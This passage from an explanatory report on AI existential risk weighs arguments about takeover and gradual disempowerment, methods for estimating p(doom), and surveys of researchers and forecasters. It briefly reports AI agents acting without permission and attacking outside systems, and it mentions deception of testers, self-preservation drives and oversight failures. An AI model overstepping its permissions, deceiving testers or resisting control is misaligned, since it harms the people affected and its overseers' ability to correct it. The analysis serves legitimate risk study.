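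Narayanan and Kapoor also object that the usual picture of superintelligence pits it against unaided human brains, when human ability comes largely from tools, which now include AI. They think few real tasks resemble chess, where a computer's speed gives it a decisive advantage. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions bear on premise 4, because a system that could foresee political events and persuade anyone to do anything would need few resources of its own. AI would refute these predictions by far outperforming the best human teams, but not by matching them.

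AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it. The evidence on how quickly AI will spread is mixed. Regulation and the risk to lives could slow its adoption in services such as air traffic control, but AI's share of Anthropic's research grew quickly during 2026, according to the company's own figures. Dkalish expects profit and the rivalry between the United States and China to help AI overcome many of the obstacles to its spread.

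On the second, Narayanan and Kapoor say that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". This claim looks too confident given that in 2026 agents at several AI companies acted without permission, and some attacked outside systems. But the damage was small, as one would expect if the world outside the laboratory limits what a badly behaved system can do.

Slow adoption offers no protection against an attacker. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), and argue that defences can limit the danger instead. They point out that programs that find security flaws far faster than people have been freely available for years, and that defenders used them to make software safer. In biology, AI may make information easier to get, but an attacker still needs materials, equipment and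 practical skill, and governments can make all of these harder to obtain or misuse. They call this approach *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They don't expect a smooth transition, particularly for hospitals, schools and power grids with weak defences.

Their essay is about people who misuse AI, but a misaligned system that escaped its developer would also be an attacker, and it would not have to wait for anyone to adopt it. Its chances of overpowering humanity would depend partly on whether the defenders had trustworthy AI systems of similar ability. If those systems came from the same developer and had acquired the same bad goals in training, they could all fail at once.

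Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world in which AI is far more advanced than today's, but say they don't know what comes after it. Their argument is a serious objection to the idea that an intelligent enough system automatically wins, but a weaker one to the possibility that people will hand over power themselves.

### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people may gradually give up control to AI. This could happen without a sudden jump in capability or any AI plotting against people. The argument starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people.

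In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies therefore need human workers and customers. Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government funded by oil revenue instead of taxes can be less attentive to its citizens. Harmful ideologies have also had a limit, since they tend to disappear when they ruin the communities that hold them.

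AI could end this dependence. A company that insists on human decisions may lose to one that lets AI decide faster, and an army faces the same pressure from its rivals. As AI does more of the work, people earn less and matter less as customers, taxpayers and soldiers. They may still vote and choose what to buy, but they would have less influence on what happens. This could happen even if every AI system did what its operator asked, so aligning each system would not solve the problem. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

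A remedy in one area can cause trouble in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, it protects people's living standards for the moment. But the government no longer needs their taxes, and they now depend on it for money, so they lose some of their political bargaining power.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. They could have unlimited entertainment but be unable to heat their homes. Suppose, for illustration, that people's incomes grow by 3% a year while the price of energy rises by 10% a year. After 24 years, their income has doubled but buys only about a fifth as much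 energy.

The last step, from absolute disempowerment to extinction, has the least support. Kulveit and colleagues say only that the process "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes". Keeping people alive might take very little of a vast AI economy's resources, and some government or machine might continue to do it out of habit or law. One of their own comparisons, with cattle on an industrial farm, suggests a dreadful future in which people are still alive but don't understand or influence the system that feeds and houses them.

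Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would drift this far without resisting. He argues that gradual scenarios include the feedback that worsens each problem but leave out the feedback that would slow it. People who expect to lose their jobs or political influence may organise against AI long before they lose the power to do so. He therefore expects major social conflict and many possible outcomes, including reversals.

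Jedlička is right that the scenario says too little about opposition, though Kulveit and colleagues do consider it. They argue that AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that AI surveillance could let a government stop protests before they grew. Neither side has a close precedent to draw on. Whether resistance succeeds may depend on timing, because it is much more likely to work while the economy and the security forces still need people.

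### Catastrophes that leave people alive

People often delegate decisions and can usually take them back, so handing decisions to machines doesn't make disempowerment permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki would count disempowerment as existential only if people had lost both their influence and any realistic means of recovering it. They apply a similar test to the collapse of civilisation, which can last for centuries and still be reversible.

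Much of the evidence against extinction isn't evidence against these other outcomes. Remote communities make it hard to kill everyone, but their survival wouldn't give humanity any say in a world that AI already ran. RAND's requirement that an AI keep operating without human maintainers doesn't apply to gradual disempowerment, because people would still be there to maintain it.

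## How do the premises add up to a probability?

The extinction argument requires all of its premises to be true, so the conclusion can't be more probable than the least likely premise. People calculate its probability by estimating how likely each premise is if all the earlier ones are true, then multiplying the estimates. If there is a 50% chance that developers build a superintelligence, and a 50% chance that they lose control of it if they do, the chance that both happen is 25%.

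### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the best-known calculation of this kind. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that AI systems would seek power nobody meant them to have and thereby cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

| Step, assuming all the steps above it | Probability | Running total |
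|---|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
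| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% in the fourth row is Carlsmith's probability of a trillion-dollar disaster if such systems are feasible, the incentives are strong and alignment is hard. The overall chance of reaching the disaster by this route is the running total, 14%.

Carlsmith gave alignment difficulty only 40%, partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release, unless a system deceived its testers. He also gave 40% to the step from disaster to disempowerment, since people might respond effectively after a trillion-dollar disaster, which would cost about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina.

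In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. Faster AI progress could explain much of an increase like that. Someone who now treats the first two premises as certain and keeps his other four figures gets 9.9%. But those four figures might change too, because Carlsmith was allowing for 50 years of work on alignment, and there would be less time for it if advanced AI arrived sooner.

Carlsmith treated these numbers as rough. When he tried low and high figures for each step, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also called the overall probability a lower bound, since AI could take power without all six steps. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

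The final step is a judgement about how bad disempowerment would be. Carlsmith doesn't estimate the chance that everyone dies. To estimate that, a reader would have to replace the final step with the probability that disempowerment ends in extinction. The total would be 2.7% if that probability is one in two, and 0.5% if it is one in ten.

Modest differences in the probability assigned to each step produce large differences in the final probability. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, six at 70% give 12%, and six at 50% give less than 2%. When Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the report, their estimates from the same six steps differed by a factor of about a million.

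### Starting from survival

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question round and ask what would have to go right. They describe four routes to survival:

- *Technical plateau*: the science is too hard, so nobody can build extremely powerful AI.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us.
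- *Oversight*: some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

AI destroys humanity only if all four routes fail. As in Carlsmith's calculation, the probabilities are conditional, so the figure for oversight is the chance that it works if the other three have already failed.

| Chance that each route works if the earlier ones fail | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|
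| 90% for each | 0.01% |
| 50% for each | 6% |
| 10% for each | 66% |
| Technical plateau 10%, ban 20%, alignment 50%, oversight 40% | 22% |
| Technical plateau 5%, ban 30%, alignment 20%, oversight 10% | 48% |

Cappelen and colleagues think the level of confidence in the top row is unreasonable, and that the risk is probably at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance still leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk below 5%, they must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work.

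These percentages aren't comparable with Carlsmith's. "Destruction" here includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The estimates also cover a few thousand years, so even small yearly risks of oversight failing add up. A safeguard with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 years. Cappelen and colleagues argue that most safeguards depend on something fallible, such as a human operator or an off-switch, and that new AI abilities will sometimes develop faster than the safeguards.

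Both methods use the same calculation. Humanity is safe if any one of Carlsmith's steps turns out false, so each step amounts to the failure of one way to survive. The methods differ in which claims people have to judge. Someone wary of speculation might give 30% to any speculative claim. If they apply that to Carlsmith's six steps, they get a 0.07% chance of catastrophe. If they apply it to the four survival routes, each route has a 70% chance of failing, and the chance of catastrophe is 24%. The same caution therefore produces a much higher estimate of catastrophe when they judge ways to survive than when they judge steps towards catastrophe.

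Cappelen and colleagues chose their framing partly to make optimists defend their assumptions. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, says the framing starts by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity, whereas most debates start by assuming that humanity will continue. Carlsmith reworded his own argument in terms of survival, and also tried cutting it to three steps. He got about 5% each time, but the agreement is a weak check because he had set out to keep his answers consistent.

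Leonard Dung's *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* proposes using both framings together. A list of survival routes will probably leave some out, which makes the risk look too high. Dung thinks, for example, that the four routes don't properly cover a world where many misaligned superintelligences hold one another in check. A list of steps to catastrophe leaves out other ways for things to go wrong, which makes the risk look too low. The first total could therefore serve as an upper bound and the second as a lower bound, provided the probabilities that go into them are right. If the lower bound came out higher than the upper bound, at least one estimate would have to be wrong.

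In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper bound but doubt that it is far too high. They compare making the estimate to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. Someone who has considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter has covered most of the likely reasons for staying away. The comparison is shaky because it relies on our experience of friends missing parties, and nobody has seen a civilisation survive superintelligence.

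### Is it a fallacy to multiply many steps?

Yudkowsky thinks that people who multiply long chains of probabilities usually get answers that are too low, an error he calls the *multiple stage fallacy*. His main example is a 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or less than 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had cleared four of them. A 50% chance at each of the other two would have left him a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets gave him about 75%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that 75% roughly corresponds to an 80% chance at one remaining hurdle and 90% at the other, figures that many forecasters would have thought overconfident.

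Part of the charge is that people forget to make each probability conditional on the earlier steps. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky, who suspects that Silver kept his original beliefs about Trump when he imagined each later hurdle, instead of updating them as if he had seen Trump clear the earlier ones.

Suppose, for example, that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that a catastrophe requires four things to go wrong. Each has a 90% chance of going wrong if alignment is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. The probability of catastrophe is then 33%. Each thing has a 50% chance of going wrong overall, but multiplying those four chances gives only 6%. This is too low because once one thing has gone wrong, alignment is probably hard, and the chance of the next going wrong rises to 82%. Ignoring this dependence would also distort an estimate based on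 a list of survival routes.

The charge is also that people avoid assigning high probabilities, so adding steps can push any estimate towards zero. If someone splits a step that deserves 50% into five parts and gives each 80%, the total falls to 33%. Each part would need 87% to keep the original figure. People may also overlook other routes to the same outcome. Soares, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, wrote in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that he agreed the risk was at least 5% but thought the figure "much too low".

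The usual reply is that multiplying conditional probabilities is correct. Carlsmith adds that some outcomes do require many things to happen, and that using fewer steps can hide this. Asking people for a single overall figure, as surveys of AI researchers do, can hide it too. Conversely, someone who wants a high total can list many separate routes to disaster and assign each a slightly inflated probability. Yudkowsky's charge is best read as a warning about the probabilities people put into the calculation. One missed forecast about an election doesn't show that such estimates are usually too low.

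Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that accounting for uncertainty lowers the estimate. Suppose the true probability of each of six steps is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. The average probability that all six happen is 1.6%, the same as if each step were at 50%, but most combinations fall below that. A typical one, with three low steps and three high, gives 0.4%. So the risk is probably lower than the average. But someone deciding what to do still needs the average, because it includes the small chance that the risk is very high.

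### Fault trees

Engineers use a *fault tree* to analyze accidents that can happen in more than one way. It starts with the accident and works back to its causes. If an event needs both of two causes, the engineer multiplies their probabilities, *a* and *b*. If either cause is enough, and the two are independent, the probability is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). When *a* and *b* are both 50%, the event has a 25% chance if it needs both causes and a 75% chance if it needs only one.

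Luuk cites fault-tree analyses of AI catastrophe by Barrett and Baum (2016) and Sotala (2018), and sets out a six-condition argument about a superintelligence that gains overwhelming power within weeks. The argument branches at one stage, where the system either already has the knowledge it needs or has to acquire it quickly. Luuk gives no probabilities. If, for illustration, there is a 30% chance that the system already knows enough, and otherwise a 20% chance that it learns fast enough, this stage has a probability of 44%. Leaving out the first possibility would reduce that to 20%.

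The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a small tree of this kind. "P(doom)" is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and they build it from four parts:

- *p*₁: AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people arrives within some chosen period.
- *p*₂: it takes over the most important decisions.
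- *p*₃: its goals are misaligned from the start.
- *p*₄: its goals are good at first, but it can't correct them when circumstances change, and disaster follows later.

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, the result is 19%, three times the 6% that the survival calculation gives when its four probabilities are 50%. The result is higher here because, after a takeover, only one of the two problems with the system's goals has to occur.

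People can also reach the same total for different reasons. Someone who is certain that such AI will arrive, and puts the other three probabilities at 30%, 30% and 50%, also gets about 20%. That person expects people to remain in charge, while the person who answered 50% throughout is unsure about all four. Growiec and Prettner know of no study that has asked experts for the four probabilities separately, so their own figures are only illustrations.

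### How much risk is growth worth?

Growiec and Prettner next ask what chance of immediate extinction a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would accept in return for faster growth. In their main case, consumption grows by 1.75% a year if people stay in charge and by 30% if a well-aligned AI takes over. The planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year. The highest acceptable risk is 1 − *W*₀/*W*₁, where *W*₀ is total welfare if people stay in charge and *W*₁ is total welfare if a well-aligned AI takes over.

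The answer depends mostly on how much people who are already well off gain from consuming more. Growiec and Prettner use a standard formula for the welfare, or *utility*, that people get from consumption *C*:

*u*(*C*) = (*C*^(1−θ) − 1) ÷ (1 − θ)

The higher θ is, the faster extra consumption loses its value. At θ = 1, where the formula becomes a logarithm, the planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction. At θ = 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the planner would accept at most 0.28%. Utility has a ceiling at that value, so no amount of growth can make up for more than a small risk of extinction.

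The 0.28% also depends on how far today's consumption is above the subsistence level, where utility is zero. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that they set it at about 47,000 times that level. People then already have more than 99% of the highest utility possible, so growth can add almost nothing. If today's consumption were 100 times subsistence, the same formula would allow a risk of about 6%. Growiec and Prettner urge caution, because economists have little basis for using this formula to judge risks to the whole species.

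They also estimate how much safety would be worth if nobody could stop AI development. Even at θ = 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of the world's consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety research. But the 87.5% figure is the value of removing the risk completely, and it doesn't show that any research programme could do so.

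### Why a small probability can still matter

A small chance of extinction can be worth reducing because so many people would die. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so lowering the probability by one in a million would save 8,200 lives in expectation (the number of lives multiplied by the change in probability). Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that, by this standard, anything that reduces the probability even slightly could plausibly score very highly. Counting the lives of future generations would raise the score further.

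Reasoning like this can seem to justify anything. If 10 quadrillion people could live in the future, a project with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction would save 10,000 lives in expectation, more than a health programme certain to save 9,000. Nobody can measure a chance that small, so supporters of almost any project could claim it. It is also unclear which policies the reasoning favours. A ban on superintelligence might prevent a takeover, but it might also deprive humanity of a technology that would have prevented extinction from another cause.

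The objection is much weaker when the probability is several percent. A 5% chance that everyone alive will die amounts to 410 million expected deaths, not counting future generations, and governments act on risks far less likely than that. Anyone who argues this way still has to defend the 5% and show that the proposed policy would lower it at a reasonable cost.

Decision-makers can avoid chasing tiny probabilities by acting only on risks above some threshold. Cappelen and colleagues quote Vredenburgh's wording of the precautionary principle, under which a decision-maker should avoid policies that carry "a suitable likelihood of a very serious harm". But when a risk builds up gradually, no single decision may reach the threshold. Suppose companies want to release 1,000 models, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. A regulator who ignored every risk below 1%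 would approve all of them, even though the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.5%.

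## What do AI researchers say about extinction risk?

Carlsmith estimated his probability step by step, while AI researchers who answer surveys usually give a single figure. The most quoted figure, 5%, is the median, or middle, answer from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in October 2023. It covers disempowerment as well as extinction.

### What AI Impacts asked in 2023

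*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a survey by AI Impacts. The organization wrote to about 20,000 people who, in the year before the survey, had published at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It offered them $50 each, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part.

Each participant got one of three extinction questions at random. Nearly all of them also answered a more general question, in which they assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

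| What researchers gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" has that result | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances have that result "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
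| The outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The mean in the top row is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. If ten researchers answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.3%, almost exactly what AI Impacts found. Campaign groups tend to quote the figures in the last column instead.

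The second row shows how much wording matters. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more probable than the outcome in the first row. Yet its median was twice as high, and the same gap had appeared in 2022. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. The forecasts of AI progress were also inconsistent. Participants gave machines a 50% chance of being better than people at every *task* by 2047, but at every *occupation* only by 2116.

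On the general question, 68% of these researchers thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one, though nearly half of that group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. AI Impacts also asked some of the researchers about other people's worries over future AI, and 55% of those asked said the worries came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

### The critics, and Grace's replies

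In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects that many of the survey's questions take an "AI-doomer" perspective. He read the questions and declined to take part, and he particularly disliked having to assume that machines will outperform people at everything. But only the general question in the bottom row requires that assumption, and the other three questions had higher means.

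Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it because its question about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. The median answer was twice as high when the question specified loss of control as the cause, which lends his objection some support.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered the main criticisms in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. One is that the response rate could make the results too high if worried researchers were more willing to take part. Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few people can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. Her best evidence is that the median is still 5% among participants who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines,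 since they are unlikely to have taken part to raise an alarm.

Some bias probably remains. If researchers who would answer 10% or more were three times as likely to take part as everyone else, the true share in the top row would be about 23% instead of 47%. Almost a quarter of the field would still give at least a one-in-ten chance to extinction or something close to it.

Critics also point out that the 2023 survey was funded by Open Philanthropy, which has ties to the effective altruism movement and its concern with existential risk. Grace says that funding for this work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to participants so that unconcerned people would answer too. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, cites a 2019 survey by another team that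 got somewhat different results. That survey covered 524 researchers from two of the same conferences, and their median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%.

Another suspicion is that people write 5% when they mean something tiny, because they think in whole percentages. Grace answers that someone who meant 0.0001% would round it to 0 or 1, not 5. An experiment with college graduates is harder for her to explain. Researchers first showed them the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". These graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

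Grace notes that only one study has found this effect, and that AI researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give slightly higher figures (a median of 9%). These points make it unlikely that the 5% is just a rounding error. But the experiment is still a reason to doubt that estimates this small are accurate to within a few percentage points, since most people have never had to use such small probabilities.

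She concedes that nobody can tell from the survey how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Some participants wrote about other disasters in their comments, and she sees some evidence that the extinction share is low. Later writers often omit this distinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for instance, reports the 14.4% mean as "extinction risk within 100 years", although the question also covered disempowerment.

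### What has changed since 2023?

The 2023 answers are three years old, and AI has since advanced much faster than the participants expected. Their combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, within 27 years. OpenAI's agents solved one in just under three. Participants surprised by this progress might now think AI is more dangerous, or they might be reassured by how current systems behave, so the 2023 answers are a poor guide to what they think today.

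AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace described the results as "coming soon". They seem not to have appeared by December 2026. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a paper from November that asked 241 language models the question in the top row, still used the 1,321 answers from 2023 as its human comparison. The models' 10% adds little independent evidence, because their training data probably includes a lot of human writing on the subject, and perhaps news reports of the survey itself.

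Opinion may have shifted towards caution. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, when AI Impacts asked researchers what rate of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower one and 38% a faster one. The questions differ, and the groups of researchers may too, so the gap doesn't show how many people changed their minds. The results also don't measure how likely researchers think extinction is, since someone could favour slowing down because of a 1% risk or because of unemployment.

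### Most worrying and most probable

A larger survey seems to contradict the one from AI Impacts. A team at University College London (UCL) asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes how the team read 3,718 answers and sorted them by topic.

| Topic | Share of answers |
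|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Many answers fell under more than one topic, so the last three rows together cover at most 8.4% of researchers. Karanam answers the question in the title by saying that the survey "suggests not".

That conclusion is stronger than the question can support. A researcher might see a 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment at some point in the future, and a 95% chance of a flood of false stories before the next election. She could truthfully tell UCL that misinformation worries her most and tell AI Impacts 5%. If every AI researcher thought as she does, UCL would have found nobody who named existential risk, and the AI Impacts median would still be 5%.

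Both patterns appear among AI Impacts' own participants. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of them how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A powerful AI system whose wrong goals lead to catastrophe came seventh when ranked by extreme concern.

An open question shows what people already have on their minds, while people asked for a probability will give one even if they have never considered the matter. UCL's results are therefore good evidence that few AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction. They don't show that researchers think it impossible, and a median estimate of 5% doesn't show that researchers are generally very worried about it. Selection bias is at least as much of a concern for UCL's sample, since AI Impacts reports that only 4% of the people UCL contacted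 responded.

### Does knowing the arguments make researchers worry?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. About a tenth of the people he emailed took part. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". Some must have agreed with both statements, which are consistent because a risk can be overstated and still deserve attention.

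Many of these experts didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety. Only 21% said they knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" the term.) Those who knew the vocabulary tended to worry more. "Scalable oversight", for example, means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people familiar with the term, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

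Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. This may be true of some people, but the correlation between familiarity with the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was weak (−0.23), so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Nearly one in ten participants were professional safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that Field belonged to. They know the terms and take the risks seriously, so even a small number of them would strengthen the correlation.

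Field also tested cause and effect by randomly assigning participants one of four short readings, including an argument about alignment by Stuart Russell and an ordinary news article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly overall, but he couldn't show that any reading had changed people's minds more than another. Five minutes of reading teaches people little about AI safety, so this is weak evidence against his explanation. People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. For example, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what "instrumental convergence" means.

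### Who ends up in the sample

People who work on existential risk give much higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI, so the answers also include other risks such as engineered diseases and nuclear war. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought disempowerment might not even make the future bad.

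These respondents know the arguments far better than the average conference author. But many chose the work because the arguments had already convinced them, and the organisers warned that their sample probably leans towards such people. The audience at a public event can be even more worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the AI Impacts question to the audience at a Harvard event before it began. The mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. The paper attributes the difference partly to who chose to come, and partly to a change in the wording and two years of progress in AI.

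Selection bias can also make a survey understate concern about AI. People who believe that AI will probably destroy humanity are less likely to build it for a living, so a survey of people who publish AI research will miss some of the most worried. Those who remain have careers in AI to protect, and often own shares in AI companies. A smaller effect of this kind probably lowered the overall figures in the 2023 survey slightly, because researchers with first degrees from Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did gave a median of 10%.

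Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complains in Scientific American that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers at those conferences might well have ranked discrimination or surveillance above extinction. Nobody has measured all these effects, and averaging the conference authors' 5% with the summit's 25% wouldn't cancel them out.

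### Individual estimates

Well-known people often give a personal P(doom), and newspapers and websites collect the figures. Side by side, they look like answers to one question.

| Person | Figure | Outcome | Period or condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99% | Existential catastrophe | None given | 2024 |
| Marcus Williams (OpenAI) | 70% | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | September 2026 |
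| Geoffrey Irving (formerly Google DeepMind and OpenAI) | About 50% | Human extinction | None given | By October 2026 |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | It "turns out catastrophic" | None given | 2023 |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | None given | By November 2025 |
| Yann LeCun | Below 1% | Existential catastrophe | None given | 2023 |

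Klainerman reports the figures from Williams and Irving, and Field cites those from Yampolskiy and LeCun. The other two appear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

Only two of the six are specifically about extinction. Bengio's and Amodei's wording would include a disaster from which humanity recovered. Williams's figure is conditional, and his overall estimate could be much lower. For example, if he thought there was an even chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that either would cut the risk to 10%, his overall estimate would be 40%.

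The period an estimate covers matters just as much. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger gave more than 10% for extinction within a decade. A constant risk of 10% per decade would reach 65% within a century, so his answer is far more pessimistic than a conference author's 10% "within the next 100 years". Another problem is that "more than" sets a minimum but no maximum. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also gave only a minimum. He said the chance that AI could lead to human extinction was "at least" 10% and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, gave no number when he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", which Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's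 human extinction warning*.

Copying figures from one list to another also introduces errors. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, which takes its figures partly from Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI, lists LeCun's estimate as below 0.01%, but the 2023 post that Field cites puts it below 1%.

An average would mostly reflect who is on the list. The six estimates in the table average about 43%, counting Amodei's as 17.5%, but adding five people who agree with LeCun would bring that below 24%. Reporters have little reason to call such people, but finding them would be easy, since more than half of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' main question in 2023 gave less than 10%.

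## What do trained forecasters say about extinction risk?

Unlike most AI researchers, *superforecasters* have a record of predicting events, mostly on political and economic questions resolved within two years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought 89 superforecasters and 80 experts together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The superforecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with the AI experts' 3%.

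### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. FRI then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated the questions and forecast again.

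FRI could not wait until 2100 to reward the most accurate forecasters, so for questions about dates after 2030 it used *reciprocal scoring*. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and scored higher the closer they came. FRI also gave prizes for good written explanations, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI.

Only about 30 of the experts answered the AI questions as specialists, since others worked on subjects such as nuclear war or disease. The experts may also have been more worried than most people in their fields. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of superforecasters, as quoted in the discussion under its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. About half the experts dropped out, but only a fifth of the superforecasters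 did.

### What the two groups predicted

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|
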